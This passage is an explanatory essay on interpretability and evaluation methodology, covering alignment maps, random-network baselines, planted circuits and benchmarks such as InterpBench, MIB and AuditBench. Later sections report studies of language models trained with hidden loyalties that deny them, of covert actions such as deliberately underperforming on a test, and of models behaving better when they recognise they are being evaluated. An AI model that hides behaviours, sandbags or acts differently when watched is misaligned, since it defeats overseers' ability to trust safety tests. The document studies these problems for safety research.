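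The algorithm-first search of this network covered 56 formulas for XOR, four of which had perfect placements, 12 in total. The two searches cover different candidates, but the gap between 12 and 114,230 suggests that the interchange test is much stricter than matching gates to activations.

The four formulas are also closely related. Two are logically equivalent ways of writing "A or B, but not both", and the other two add a redundant check that A or B is 1. The choice of location is harder to dismiss, because in both of the shorter formulas the step that checks for "A or B" fits either of two neurons, as with the two copies of u.

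As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. The labelling counts are lower bounds, because here the researchers searched only circuits that omit at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one labelling, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

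Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. The reduction fits the researchers' expectation that a network trained on more gates has less unused capacity.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Joining any of these to the untouched earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network. So larger networks can have many circuits too, although a digit classifier is still far simpler than a language model.

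### A map that can fit any algorithm

The placements above assume that each step of the algorithm has its own neurons. Distributed alignment search, the method behind the disputed direction in GPT-2's layer 8, looks for directions instead. Both approaches are special cases of using an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps one coordinate, converts the result back into activations, and lets the network continue. This tests single neurons when the map leaves the activations unchanged, and directions when the map is a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function.

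Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test meaningless. For any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, there is a map with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
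- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The hand-made XOR network fails the second assumption because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same values of u and v. Those values don't determine A, so no map could align the network with an algorithm that uses A on its own. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind language models, satisfy the second assumption with probability one before training, if rounding is ignored.

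XOR also illustrates the idea of the proof. Take a layer of two neurons that has different activations for each of the four inputs. Number the inputs 1 (0 and 0), 2 (0 and 1), 3 (1 and 0) and 4 (1 and 1). The researcher wants to show that the first coordinate stores A. She constructs the map in three steps:

1. She maps the activations for input 1 to the coordinates (1, 1), those for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. The first coordinate now reveals A, which is 0 for inputs 1 and 2 and 1 for inputs 3 and 4.
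2. She considers a swap of the first coordinate, with input 1 as the base and input 4 as the source. The result is (4, 1). No input produces this pair, so she is free to choose which activations it stands for.
3. She works out the algorithm's answer. A is 1 from the source and B is 0 from the base, so the answer should be 1. She therefore maps (4, 1) to some activations that make the network output 1.

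She repeats the last two steps for the other 11 mixed pairs, each time choosing activations she hasn't used, so that the map stays reversible. The accuracy is then 100%, even if the network never uses A as a separate step. The map contains the correct answer to every swap, and the network only has to output it.

The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. It never runs out of activations, because the swaps can be put in a numbered list, while the activations that lead to any given output form a continuous region with more points than even an infinite list can hold.

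Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. They prove only that a suitable map exists, and a computer might not be able to learn it from a limited number of examples. So they also trained maps using reversible neural networks of different sizes.

### Aligning untrained networks

One experiment trained a small network to classify whether, given four lists of numbers, the statements "the first two lists are equal" and "the last two lists are equal" have the same truth value. The trained network was right more than 99% of the time.

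Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that first checks each pair and then compares the results. With a rotation as the map, the accuracy of the interventions fell substantially in the third layer, but with a more complex map it was nearly perfect in every layer. The evidence that the network stores the two checks in its earlier layers therefore depends on the choice of map. The most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

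An algorithm whose only intermediate step is to copy the first list scored about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for it, since the network's activations seem to contain the first list. This failure shows that a map may exist in theory and still be hard to find.

They also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABBA ("Anna and Paul … Paul gave a ticket to") or ABAB. The models had 31 to 410 million parameters, and only those with 160 million or more learned the task.

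With a complex map, interventions on untrained models of every size were 100% accurate. The trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters scored lower than their untrained versions, although they still aligned with the algorithm. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but with the most complex map its score was nearly perfect at every step tested. When the map was a rotation, the score roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

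These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model cannot complete the sentences, so it can't be running an algorithm that does. Most of the ability measured by the score must come from the map.

A further experiment supports this. The earlier test sentences were new, but they used names from the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names it had not been trained on, its accuracy was low. A map that captured how the model represents name order should have worked for any names.

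### Underspecification and overdetermination

Several explanations can pass the same test for two different reasons, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates.

Underspecification means that the evidence fits several explanations, and only further evidence or assumptions can decide between them. For example, the two labellings of u and v fit the same activations, but one is wrong about what happens when u changes.

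A behaviour is overdetermined when several mechanisms are each enough to produce it, as with GPT-2's backup heads. If a network contains two complete XOR circuits and outputs 1 when either of them does, a description of either circuit is correct, but it would be a mistake to report one as the only mechanism.

Some of the 85 perfect circuits may be independent mechanisms, while others may be the same mechanism with a harmless connection added. The counts from the small networks don't distinguish between these cases.

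*Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers address underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, and overdetermination by trying more kinds of intervention. In the network with two XOR circuits, for example, disabling the circuits separately and then together would show that one is a spare.

The paper associates underspecification mainly with methods that only read activations, and overdetermination with methods that intervene. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues does not fit this division neatly. Their method intervenes, but it fails because it allows too many maps, and the natural remedy would be to allow fewer.

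### The same method on a random network

The title of *Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

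*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an equivalent for AI. The researchers replaced BERT's weights with random numbers and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated significantly with whether the sentence was positive, though these correlations would probably stop being significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations, and it predicted sentiment with non-trivial accuracy on sentences outside its training data.

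A likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about the words in a sentence, and the probe can use it to learn which words are positive. In that case, the probe's accuracy shows that information about sentiment is available, but not that BERT learned to compute it.

The proposed test compares the real network with random ones:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score.
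2. Replace the network's weights with random numbers and apply the method again. Repeat this B times.
3. Count the random networks that score at least as well as the trained one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value.

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Suppose a probe scores 85% on a trained network and between 64% and 72% on 20 random ones, averaging 68%. The result is just significant at the usual 5% level. The probe beats a coin toss by 35 points, but only about 17 of those points come from training. When the researchers applied the test to probing, it eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced effect sizes.

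The complex alignment maps would also have failed the test, because untrained Pythia models scored 100% with them and no trained model could do better. With a rotation, the trained 410-million-parameter model would probably pass.

*Dead Salmons* calls this kind of correction a low bar, and a method can pass it and still mislead in several ways:

- Two incompatible explanations may both do better on the trained network than on random ones, and the test can't choose between them.
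- A probe for sentiment may beat the random networks only because training improved how the network represents words in general.
- A probe can detect information that the trained network contains but never uses.

The test can also be too strict, because a random network sometimes contains a mechanism. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. An explanation of how those networks computed the gate need not be a false discovery.

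Researchers can answer narrower questions with other comparisons. *Dead Salmons* suggests randomising only one block of the network, rotating its activations at random, shuffling the labels, or using a partly trained version. Several of these need no retraining and take little compute even for large models.

### Fewer maps, fuller reports or practical use

The simplest response to the theorem is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. But they cite evidence that some features are not stored this way, including a finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Without the linear assumption, a researcher has to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do this.

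They say they cannot formally justify trusting rotations, though they find it tempting because the scores followed Pythia's own accuracy so closely. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. Testing the map on new names is a useful additional check because it doesn't require deciding how complex a map may be.

Preferring simpler explanations does not always narrow them down to one. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, more than one explanation remained even when only the sparsest circuits were kept. In the hand-made network with two copies of u, "OR is in the first copy" and "OR is in the second copy" are equally simple, so no rule based on simplicity can separate them.

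*Dead Salmons* accepts the ambiguity but would require researchers to report it. They should define the estimand by stating which questions the explanation has to answer, what forms it may take, and how they measure its errors. For interchange-intervention accuracy, the questions are the swaps, the permitted forms are alignments between an algorithm and the network, and the error is the share of wrong answers. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them. For the two copies of u, they would report all three possible locations for OR.

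Researchers could still choose the questions or the permitted forms so that a favoured explanation wins, but readers could see that they had. Asking fewer questions would not make the explanation unique either, because removing questions can increase the number of explanations that answer them all perfectly but cannot reduce it.

Another option is to stop requiring a unique explanation and judge explanations by their usefulness. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions from different underlying quantities. They interpret the dispute over patched directions similarly, because Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that it can predict and control a network's behaviour. *Dead Salmons* also takes a pragmatic view, but warns that tests of usefulness can produce false discoveries too if they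 lack a random comparison or an estimate of uncertainty.

Whether two explanations are interchangeable then depends on how they will be used. Two gate labels that differ only for values that never occur predict the network's answers equally well. In the network with two XOR circuits, either circuit alone also predicts every answer. But if an engineer knows about only one of the circuits and disables it to stop the network from computing XOR, the network's answers won't change.

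## Models built to contain a known mechanism or objective

An engineer who builds a network with two XOR circuits knows that both are there. Several groups of researchers therefore choose a mechanism or behaviour, build a model that contains it, and check whether a method for explaining or auditing models finds it.

### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An operation that handles each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that moves information between positions becomes an attention head.

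Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the network holds these values:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The MLP writes 1 for an "x" and 0 otherwise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The attention head averages those values up to this position | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler builds a graph of the program's operations and lists the values each can take. It then translates each operation into a ready-made block of weights and assigns the blocks to layers. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. In this example the stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve describe the input, and the other two hold the table's two rows. A researcher can identify the exact number that records whether a letter is an "x".

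A compiled network is tidier than any trained network. Most of its weights are zero, and its variables never share dimensions, whereas variables in language models are thought to do so. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained the compression to preserve the final output and the output of every layer. The fraction program still worked when compressed to six dimensions.

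A compressed network that sorts numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and those of the original network stayed around 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The original network stored each number's target position as a row of on-off values, while the compressed one seemed to store it as a single quantity. Training had changed the mechanism while preserving the behaviour, so the compiler's labels were no longer an exact ground truth for the compressed network.

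### Three losses and one loophole

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, train a new network to follow a known circuit. They first decide which of its heads and MLPs should carry out each step, and the remaining components are supposed to have no influence on the answer. Training then minimises three losses:

- The behaviour loss penalises wrong answers when nobody interferes with the network.
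- The interchange loss makes the same interchange intervention in the known circuit and in the network, and penalises any difference between their outputs.
- The strictness loss swaps the value of a component outside the circuit for its value on another input, and penalises any departure from the correct answer.

The first two losses come from an earlier method. Gupta and colleagues added the third, and they explain why with a network that should compute 3x + 2. Only one of its three nodes belongs to the circuit. In our version of the example, which uses invented values, node a is the circuit and holds 3x, b holds x, c holds 2 − x, and the output is the sum of all three. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the researcher swaps in values from a run with input 4.

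| Node swapped | a, b, c | Output | Output the circuit requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 |
| a | 12, 1, 1 | 14 | 14 |
| b | 3, 4, 1 | 8 | 5 |
| c | 3, 1, −2 | 2 | 5 |

The behaviour loss uses the first row and the interchange loss uses the second, so both are zero. Neither loss detects that b and c each pass x to the output, because their contributions cancel. The strictness loss uses the last two rows, each of which has a squared error of 9. If b held 0 and c held 2, all three losses would be zero.

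The same problem appeared in networks trained without the strictness loss, where several components outside the intended circuit affected the output. In networks trained with the loss, swapping such a component usually changed nothing, and in the worst case among the main networks it changed 9% of the outputs.

The benchmark contains 86 networks, 85 of which follow compiled programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from another collection. The remaining network follows a simplified indirect-object circuit with three steps. The paper's evaluation covers this network and 16 of the program networks, which perform tasks such as removing repeated words or flagging spam. The other 69 were added to the benchmark later.

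### How true the planted circuit is

A component that always contributes 2 passes the strictness test, but setting it to zero changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues found this pattern when they replaced single components outside the circuit. Replacing them with their average values had almost no effect, but replacing them with zeros sometimes had a large one. They say the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely true, though many researchers consider zeros an unreliable replacement.

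A harder check replaces everything outside the circuit at once. When the replacements were averages, the accuracy of the 14 classification networks ranged from 63% to 100%. The output of the network for the fraction program was never within 0.05 of the right fraction, and was within 0.25 only 84% of the time. So a circuit that is correct by construction can fail the kind of faithfulness test that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2. Such a large intervention may put the network in a state that no real input produces, but tests on natural networks carry the same risk.

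Another possible reason is that the strictness loss swapped only one outside component at a time, so backup components could still form. For the 69 later networks, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the outside components together to discourage such backups.

They measured realism in two ways. First, they compared the distribution of weights in a planted network and a compiled one with that in a network of the same size trained normally on the fraction task. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the planted network scored 0.16 and the compiled one 6.87. Second, they ran a circuit-finding method at many settings, disabled the parts it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across settings, the planted networks' accuracy correlated with that of ordinary networks at 0.80, compared with 0.57 for the compiled networks.

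Both results favour planted networks over compiled ones. But the "ordinary" networks here are tiny and each learned one task, so neither result shows that a planted circuit resembles a circuit in a language model.

### Five circuit-finding methods

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, cutting one connection at a time and leaving it cut if the output barely changes.
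- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every cut at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change.
- EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between two inputs.
- Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches off as many components as it can without spoiling the output.
- An edge-level version of subnetwork probing masks connections instead of components.

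The score was the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average. The table compares ACDC with each of the other methods, and its last column gives the chance that ACDC's score on one randomly chosen network is higher than the other method's score on another.

| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
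|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |

ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients are therefore statistically tied for first, followed closely by edge-level probing, then node-level probing, and finally EAP. Testing against known circuits separated ACDC from node-level probing, which an earlier comparison using circuits found by hand could not do.

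The p-value of 0.0004 evidently comes from a paired test, which compares the methods network by network, although the paper names a test for unrelated samples. The unrounded value, 0.000427, is 28/65,536, and 65,536 is the number of ways to assign plus or minus signs to 16 paired differences. A paired test is the better choice here, and an unpaired test with the same effect size would give about 0.02. The result remains significant after correction for the ten comparisons between the five methods, but the result for edge-level probing does not.

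Node-level probing may have done worse partly because of how it was scored. The method selects components, so Gupta and colleagues counted a connection as selected whenever the components at both ends were selected.

The way the mechanism was planted may explain the other results. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every intervention gave a perfect result. EAP and subnetwork probing depend on gradients. Suppose an output rises one for one with a component's value until that value reaches 1, then stays flat. If the value is 4, the gradient is zero, so EAP predicts that replacing the value with 0 will not change the output, but the output falls by 1. Integrated gradients use the average gradient between 0 and 4, which is 0.25, and 0.25 × 4 gives the correct effect. This may be why the small gradients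 did not affect that method.

### Known and unknown circuits in one benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested circuit-finding methods on both kinds of network. They trained their own network with a known indirect-object circuit and scored the methods on it by AUROC. They also used GPT-2 small and three larger language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true circuits there, so they scored faithfulness over many circuit sizes:

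distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1,

where f(k) is the share of the full model's logit difference that survives when the circuit keeps a proportion k of the connections. A distance of 0 is best.

The next table gives results for the indirect-object task. Except where it says otherwise, the methods replaced values with those from a contrasting sentence.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC | GPT-2: distance |
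|---|---|---|
| EAP, integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacing values with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned mask on connections | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow, no interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching measures the effect that EAP estimates. It was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Across all ten methods in the study, the correlation between the rankings on GPT-2 and on the known circuit is about zero, or roughly 0.35 without exact patching.

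Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of cutting many at once. The second limitation applies equally to GPT-2, where exact patching ranked first.

The AUROC column measures whether the method ranks the planted connections highest, while the distance column measures whether the selected connections reproduce the output, which many different sets could do in a network with spare pathways. Over half of the range of k, the circuits keep at least half the connections, so a small distance is weak evidence that a method can pick out a compact mechanism. The AUROC scores come from a single network, where random rankings scored 0.44 instead of 0.5, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little.

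The same method can also perform differently on different known circuits. EAP came last in InterpBench, but on Mueller and colleagues' planted network it did about as well as its integrated-gradient versions. Measured performance may depend as much on how researchers plant a circuit as on which method they use to look for it.

The second half of MIB tests methods for finding one variable of an algorithm inside a layer. Distributed alignment search did best, although it has an advantage because it learns its directions from the algorithm it is scored on. Sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activity as a large set of features with only a few active at a time, did no better than plain neurons. When the variable was a city's continent and the model was Gemma-2, alignment search averaged 75% accuracy, neurons 66% and autoencoder features 64%.

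All the methods did poorly at finding the "carry the one" step in addition. Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not contain such a step, or may store it in a form these methods cannot find. Testing the methods on a model built to contain a carry step would show which of them can find it.

Later work has mostly improved the scores that don't require a known circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight new circuit-finding methods from three teams. Combining several methods improved these scores, as did dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples. But none of the new methods has a score for how well it recovers the known circuit.

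One of the combined methods raised a second faithfulness score, the average of f(k), from 1.85 to 2.43 on GPT-2. The full model scores 1, so the selected circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than GPT-2 does. Because finding components that help with the task raises the score, the increase does not show a closer match to GPT-2's mechanism.

### Planted behaviours

Researchers can also plant a behaviour without deciding which components will produce it. They then know what the model learned to do, but not how it does it.

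In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as deferring to users to please them, opposing AI regulation, and having a secret loyalty. The models do not admit to the behaviour when asked. The researchers also built an AI agent that investigates a model with whatever tools they allow it. Running the same agent on the same models with different tools shows which tools help.

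Unlike the router's log, this is a proper experiment, because the researchers choose the tools and the models stay the same. But the result is an average over these particular models, and 56 models with only 14 behaviours among them amount to fewer than 56 independent tests. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error would be 6.7 percentage points if the models were independent, and 13.4 if success depended entirely on the behaviour.

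The answer key may also be incomplete. Training a model to hide a loyalty could give it unintended habits, and an agent that correctly reported one would lose marks.

An auditor of real models also needs to know how often a tool raises a false alarm. Suppose an agent finds a planted behaviour in 80% of the models that have one and reports one in 20% of the models that don't. A test in which every model has a planted behaviour would measure only the first rate. But if only one real model in twenty has a hidden behaviour, about five of every six alarms will be false. A null test, which runs the agent on models with nothing planted, would measure the false alarm rate.

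*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes two methods that compare a model with a reference version, and tests both on AuditBench. The first subtracts the old weights from the new ones. Any such table of differences can be written as

σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

a sum of simple patterns in order of size. Keeping only the largest pattern isolated the planted behaviours, which suggests that the extra training had concentrated its effect in very few directions.

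The second method needs only the models' scores for each possible next word. Suppose the altered model gives a revealing word a score of −1 and an ordinary word a score of 4, while the reference model gives them −5 and 4. The altered model will almost never write the revealing word, even though the extra training raised that word's score by 4. In a simple version of the method, the auditor adds twice the difference between the models' scores to the altered model's scores. The revealing word then scores 7 and the ordinary word still scores 4, so the revealing word becomes the more likely of the two.

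### From planted to natural cases

Planted tests are useful because some errors show up nowhere else. *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption* (Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about causal methods in general. Randomised trials are expensive and sometimes unethical. Synthetic data supply the missing counterfactuals and let a researcher break one assumption at a time to see how a method fails. MIB gives an example from inside networks, where exact patching did best on GPT-2 but failed on a planted circuit. The GPT-2 results alone gave no sign of that failure.

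Poinsot and colleagues also warn that researchers often design synthetic tests to show off their own methods, and can only include complications they have thought of. They cite an earlier experiment in which changing only the outcome equations of a standard benchmark, to make the treatment's effect linear, altered the ranking of the methods.

They also examined RealCause, a tool that learns from real data and generates new data with a chosen effect. On one dataset with a true average effect of 4.02, the published error was 0.17. When they repeated the run with 20 random seeds, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. Across 100 versions of the dataset, it averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. A benchmark with such errors can rank methods by how closely they match the generator's mistakes.

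The most direct evidence that planted circuits differ from natural ones comes from the indirect-object task. Gupta and colleagues swapped single components in GPT-2 and in their planted network and counted how often the answer became wrong. In GPT-2, swapping a component in the published circuit made the answer wrong in 2.8% of cases on average, compared with 0.9% for the other components, leaving out the first MLP. In the planted network, the figure was 99% for the median component inside the circuit and at most 0.1% for any component outside it. GPT-2 apparently uses many redundant components for the task, while the planted network depends completely on a few. A method could therefore find the planted circuit easily and still miss most of what GPT-2 does.

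Planted behaviours may differ from natural ones in a similar way. If extra training concentrates its changes in a few directions, a tool that looks for such changes will do well on AuditBench. A behaviour learned gradually from the original training data might not be concentrated this way, and there would be no earlier version of the model to compare it with. But developers also use extra training on their products, so unintended behaviours that arise at that stage could be just as concentrated. Researchers can't tell from planted models alone, but they could apply the weight comparison to a model that acquired an unwanted habit by accident in ordinary training and see whether the largest pattern still contains it.

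Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks a minimum bar. Gupta and colleagues go further and describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on it will not give faithful results on large models either. That inference holds only if planted circuits are easier to find than natural ones for every method. The sharp separation between what is inside and outside the circuit makes planted circuits easier to find for methods that intervene, but the tiny gradients may make them harder to find for methods like EAP. A failure might therefore reflect the training procedure more than the method.

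Planting the same circuit by several procedures would help separate the two. Researchers could stop training before the interventions give perfect results, build in backup pathways like GPT-2's, or spread each step over many heads. If a method fails on every version, the method itself is probably at fault. If its rank among methods changes between versions, as EAP's did between InterpBench and MIB, its score on any one version is weak evidence of how well it would work on a language model.

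## Safety tests that the tested model may recognise

A developer who trains a model to stop deceiving people usually tests it in staged scenarios before and after the training. If the model deceives less afterwards, it may have become more honest, or it may have recognised the scenarios as tests and behaved better than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Like difficulty in the router example, it can affect the outcome even if no one has recorded it.

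### From 13% to 0.4%

The best-known case comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In one scenario, a model taking a chemistry test finds documentation suggesting that it will not be deployed if it scores too well, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose.

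The researchers trained two models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training data and included more than 180 scenarios. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

The models' chains of thought, the working they write before acting, often mentioned that the scenario looked like a test. To see whether this mattered, the researchers edited the chains of thought. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes the edits as injecting or removing reasoning about being evaluated. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning treated the scenario as a test and more common when it did not. The scenario was the same in both versions, so this is causal evidence. Schoen and colleagues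 concluded that awareness of being tested might account for part of the fall.

They also saw stated awareness rise from 2% to 20.6% in a separate training run that focused on capabilities, so a model can start noticing tests, or mentioning them, without any training against deception. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the open model OLMo 3. Its stated awareness was much higher after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers than after the two earlier stages of training.

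### Where awareness sits in the graph

In the causal graph, scenario and training each affect both awareness and behaviour, and awareness also affects behaviour. The role of awareness depends on what the researcher compares.

Suppose a researcher compares dramatic scenarios with ordinary ones to learn whether high stakes lead to deception. If the dramatic scenarios also read more like fiction, the model will recognise more of them as tests. Writing style is then a confounder that works through the model's awareness of being tested, and it could hide a real effect of the stakes.

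Comparing runs with and without stated awareness has a similar problem, because the scenario influences both awareness and behaviour. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sent each of 55 harmful requests to Qwen3-32B 500 times. The model refused 80% of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the user was testing its safety, and 35% of the time when it showed no awareness. Weighting requests equally, rather than responses, reduces this gap from 45 percentage points to 35. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to which requests prompt the model to mention testing.

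In the anti-scheming study, the models faced the same kinds of scenario before and after training, so differences between scenarios do not confound the comparison. Awareness of being tested may mediate the training's effect, meaning that training changes awareness, which then changes behaviour. The measured fall correctly estimates how training changed behaviour in these tests, and the error arises only if someone assumes the same fall in deployment. The table gives an invented example in which training only makes the model better at spotting tests.

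| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios the model recognises | 10% | 90% |
| Covert actions when it recognises the test | 4% | 4% |
| Covert actions when it doesn't | 14% | 14% |
| Covert actions in the whole test | 13% | 5% |
| Covert actions in deployment, with nothing to recognise | 14% | 14% |

Discarding the runs in which the model says it is being tested would give the right answer here, but not if some scenarios look more like tests than others. After training, the scenarios the model didn't recognise would be the least test-like ones, and it might behave differently in those for reasons other than failing to recognise a test.

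The size of the fall limits how much of it awareness can explain. If training changed only awareness, and awareness never made covert actions more likely, the trained model would have to recognise at least 97% of the scenarios for the rate to fall from 13% to 0.4%. A rise in awareness from 2% to 20.6% could lower the rate only to about 10.5%, even if the model never acted covertly when aware. Awareness could therefore explain the whole fall only if the model usually recognised the tests without mentioning it.

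### Awareness that the model does not state

Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by having another language model read its reasoning and count remarks about testing. The UK AI Security Institute compared this count with the model's answers to a direct question after the interaction. Anthropic published the results for two versions of Claude in a system card, a developer's account of how it tested a model, and Donnelly and colleagues report them.

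| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Judged only by its remarks, the newer model seemed much less aware that it was being tested. Asking a model directly can also mislead, because the question may raise a suspicion that the model did not have while working.

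The gap is even larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares real ChatGPT conversations with transcripts of the model taking the scheming tests from the anti-scheming study and tests of cheating at assigned tasks.

| | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, shown the transcript, calls it an evaluation | at least 98.9% | 5.38% |
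| The model's reasoning says it is being evaluated | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning discusses how it is overseen | 61.9% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

So 97%, the rate needed to explain the o3 result, is a plausible share of tests for a model to be able to recognise. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not have recognised it during the task, or may not have acted on it.

Developers' reports for 2026 also distinguish stated from unstated awareness of being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more stated awareness than in earlier models. It also reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes rates of awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party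 notes, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model privately considered it might be in a test.

Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that the model often stated that it was being tested and that the suite consisted of variants of only three scenarios. Anthropic therefore assumed that the model was highly aware of being tested throughout the suite, even when it did not say so. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* argues that this later card still underestimates the model's awareness of being tested.

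### Reading awareness from activations

A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it may not settle whether the model recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At its best layer, each probe separated deployment prompts from evaluation prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5. On a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no stated awareness of being evaluated. The correlation between the probe's score and stated awareness never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction.

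This mismatch could mean that models recognise tests without saying so, or that the probe detects something else. The deployment prompts came from people's chats with ChatGPT, while the evaluation prompts came from benchmarks, which have a different format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that much of the apparent ability to detect evaluations depends on format. When the researchers moved material between formats, the best AUROC was only 0.622. On another test, the ability broke down in 13 of 36 models after even a neutral rewrite of the questions. Format is therefore a confounder for any label based on where a prompt came from.

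To get a better label, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. They first trained it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that does this, then trained it to stop discussing evaluations or the sign in its reasoning. The sign provides built-in ground truth, as the planted circuits and behaviours do.

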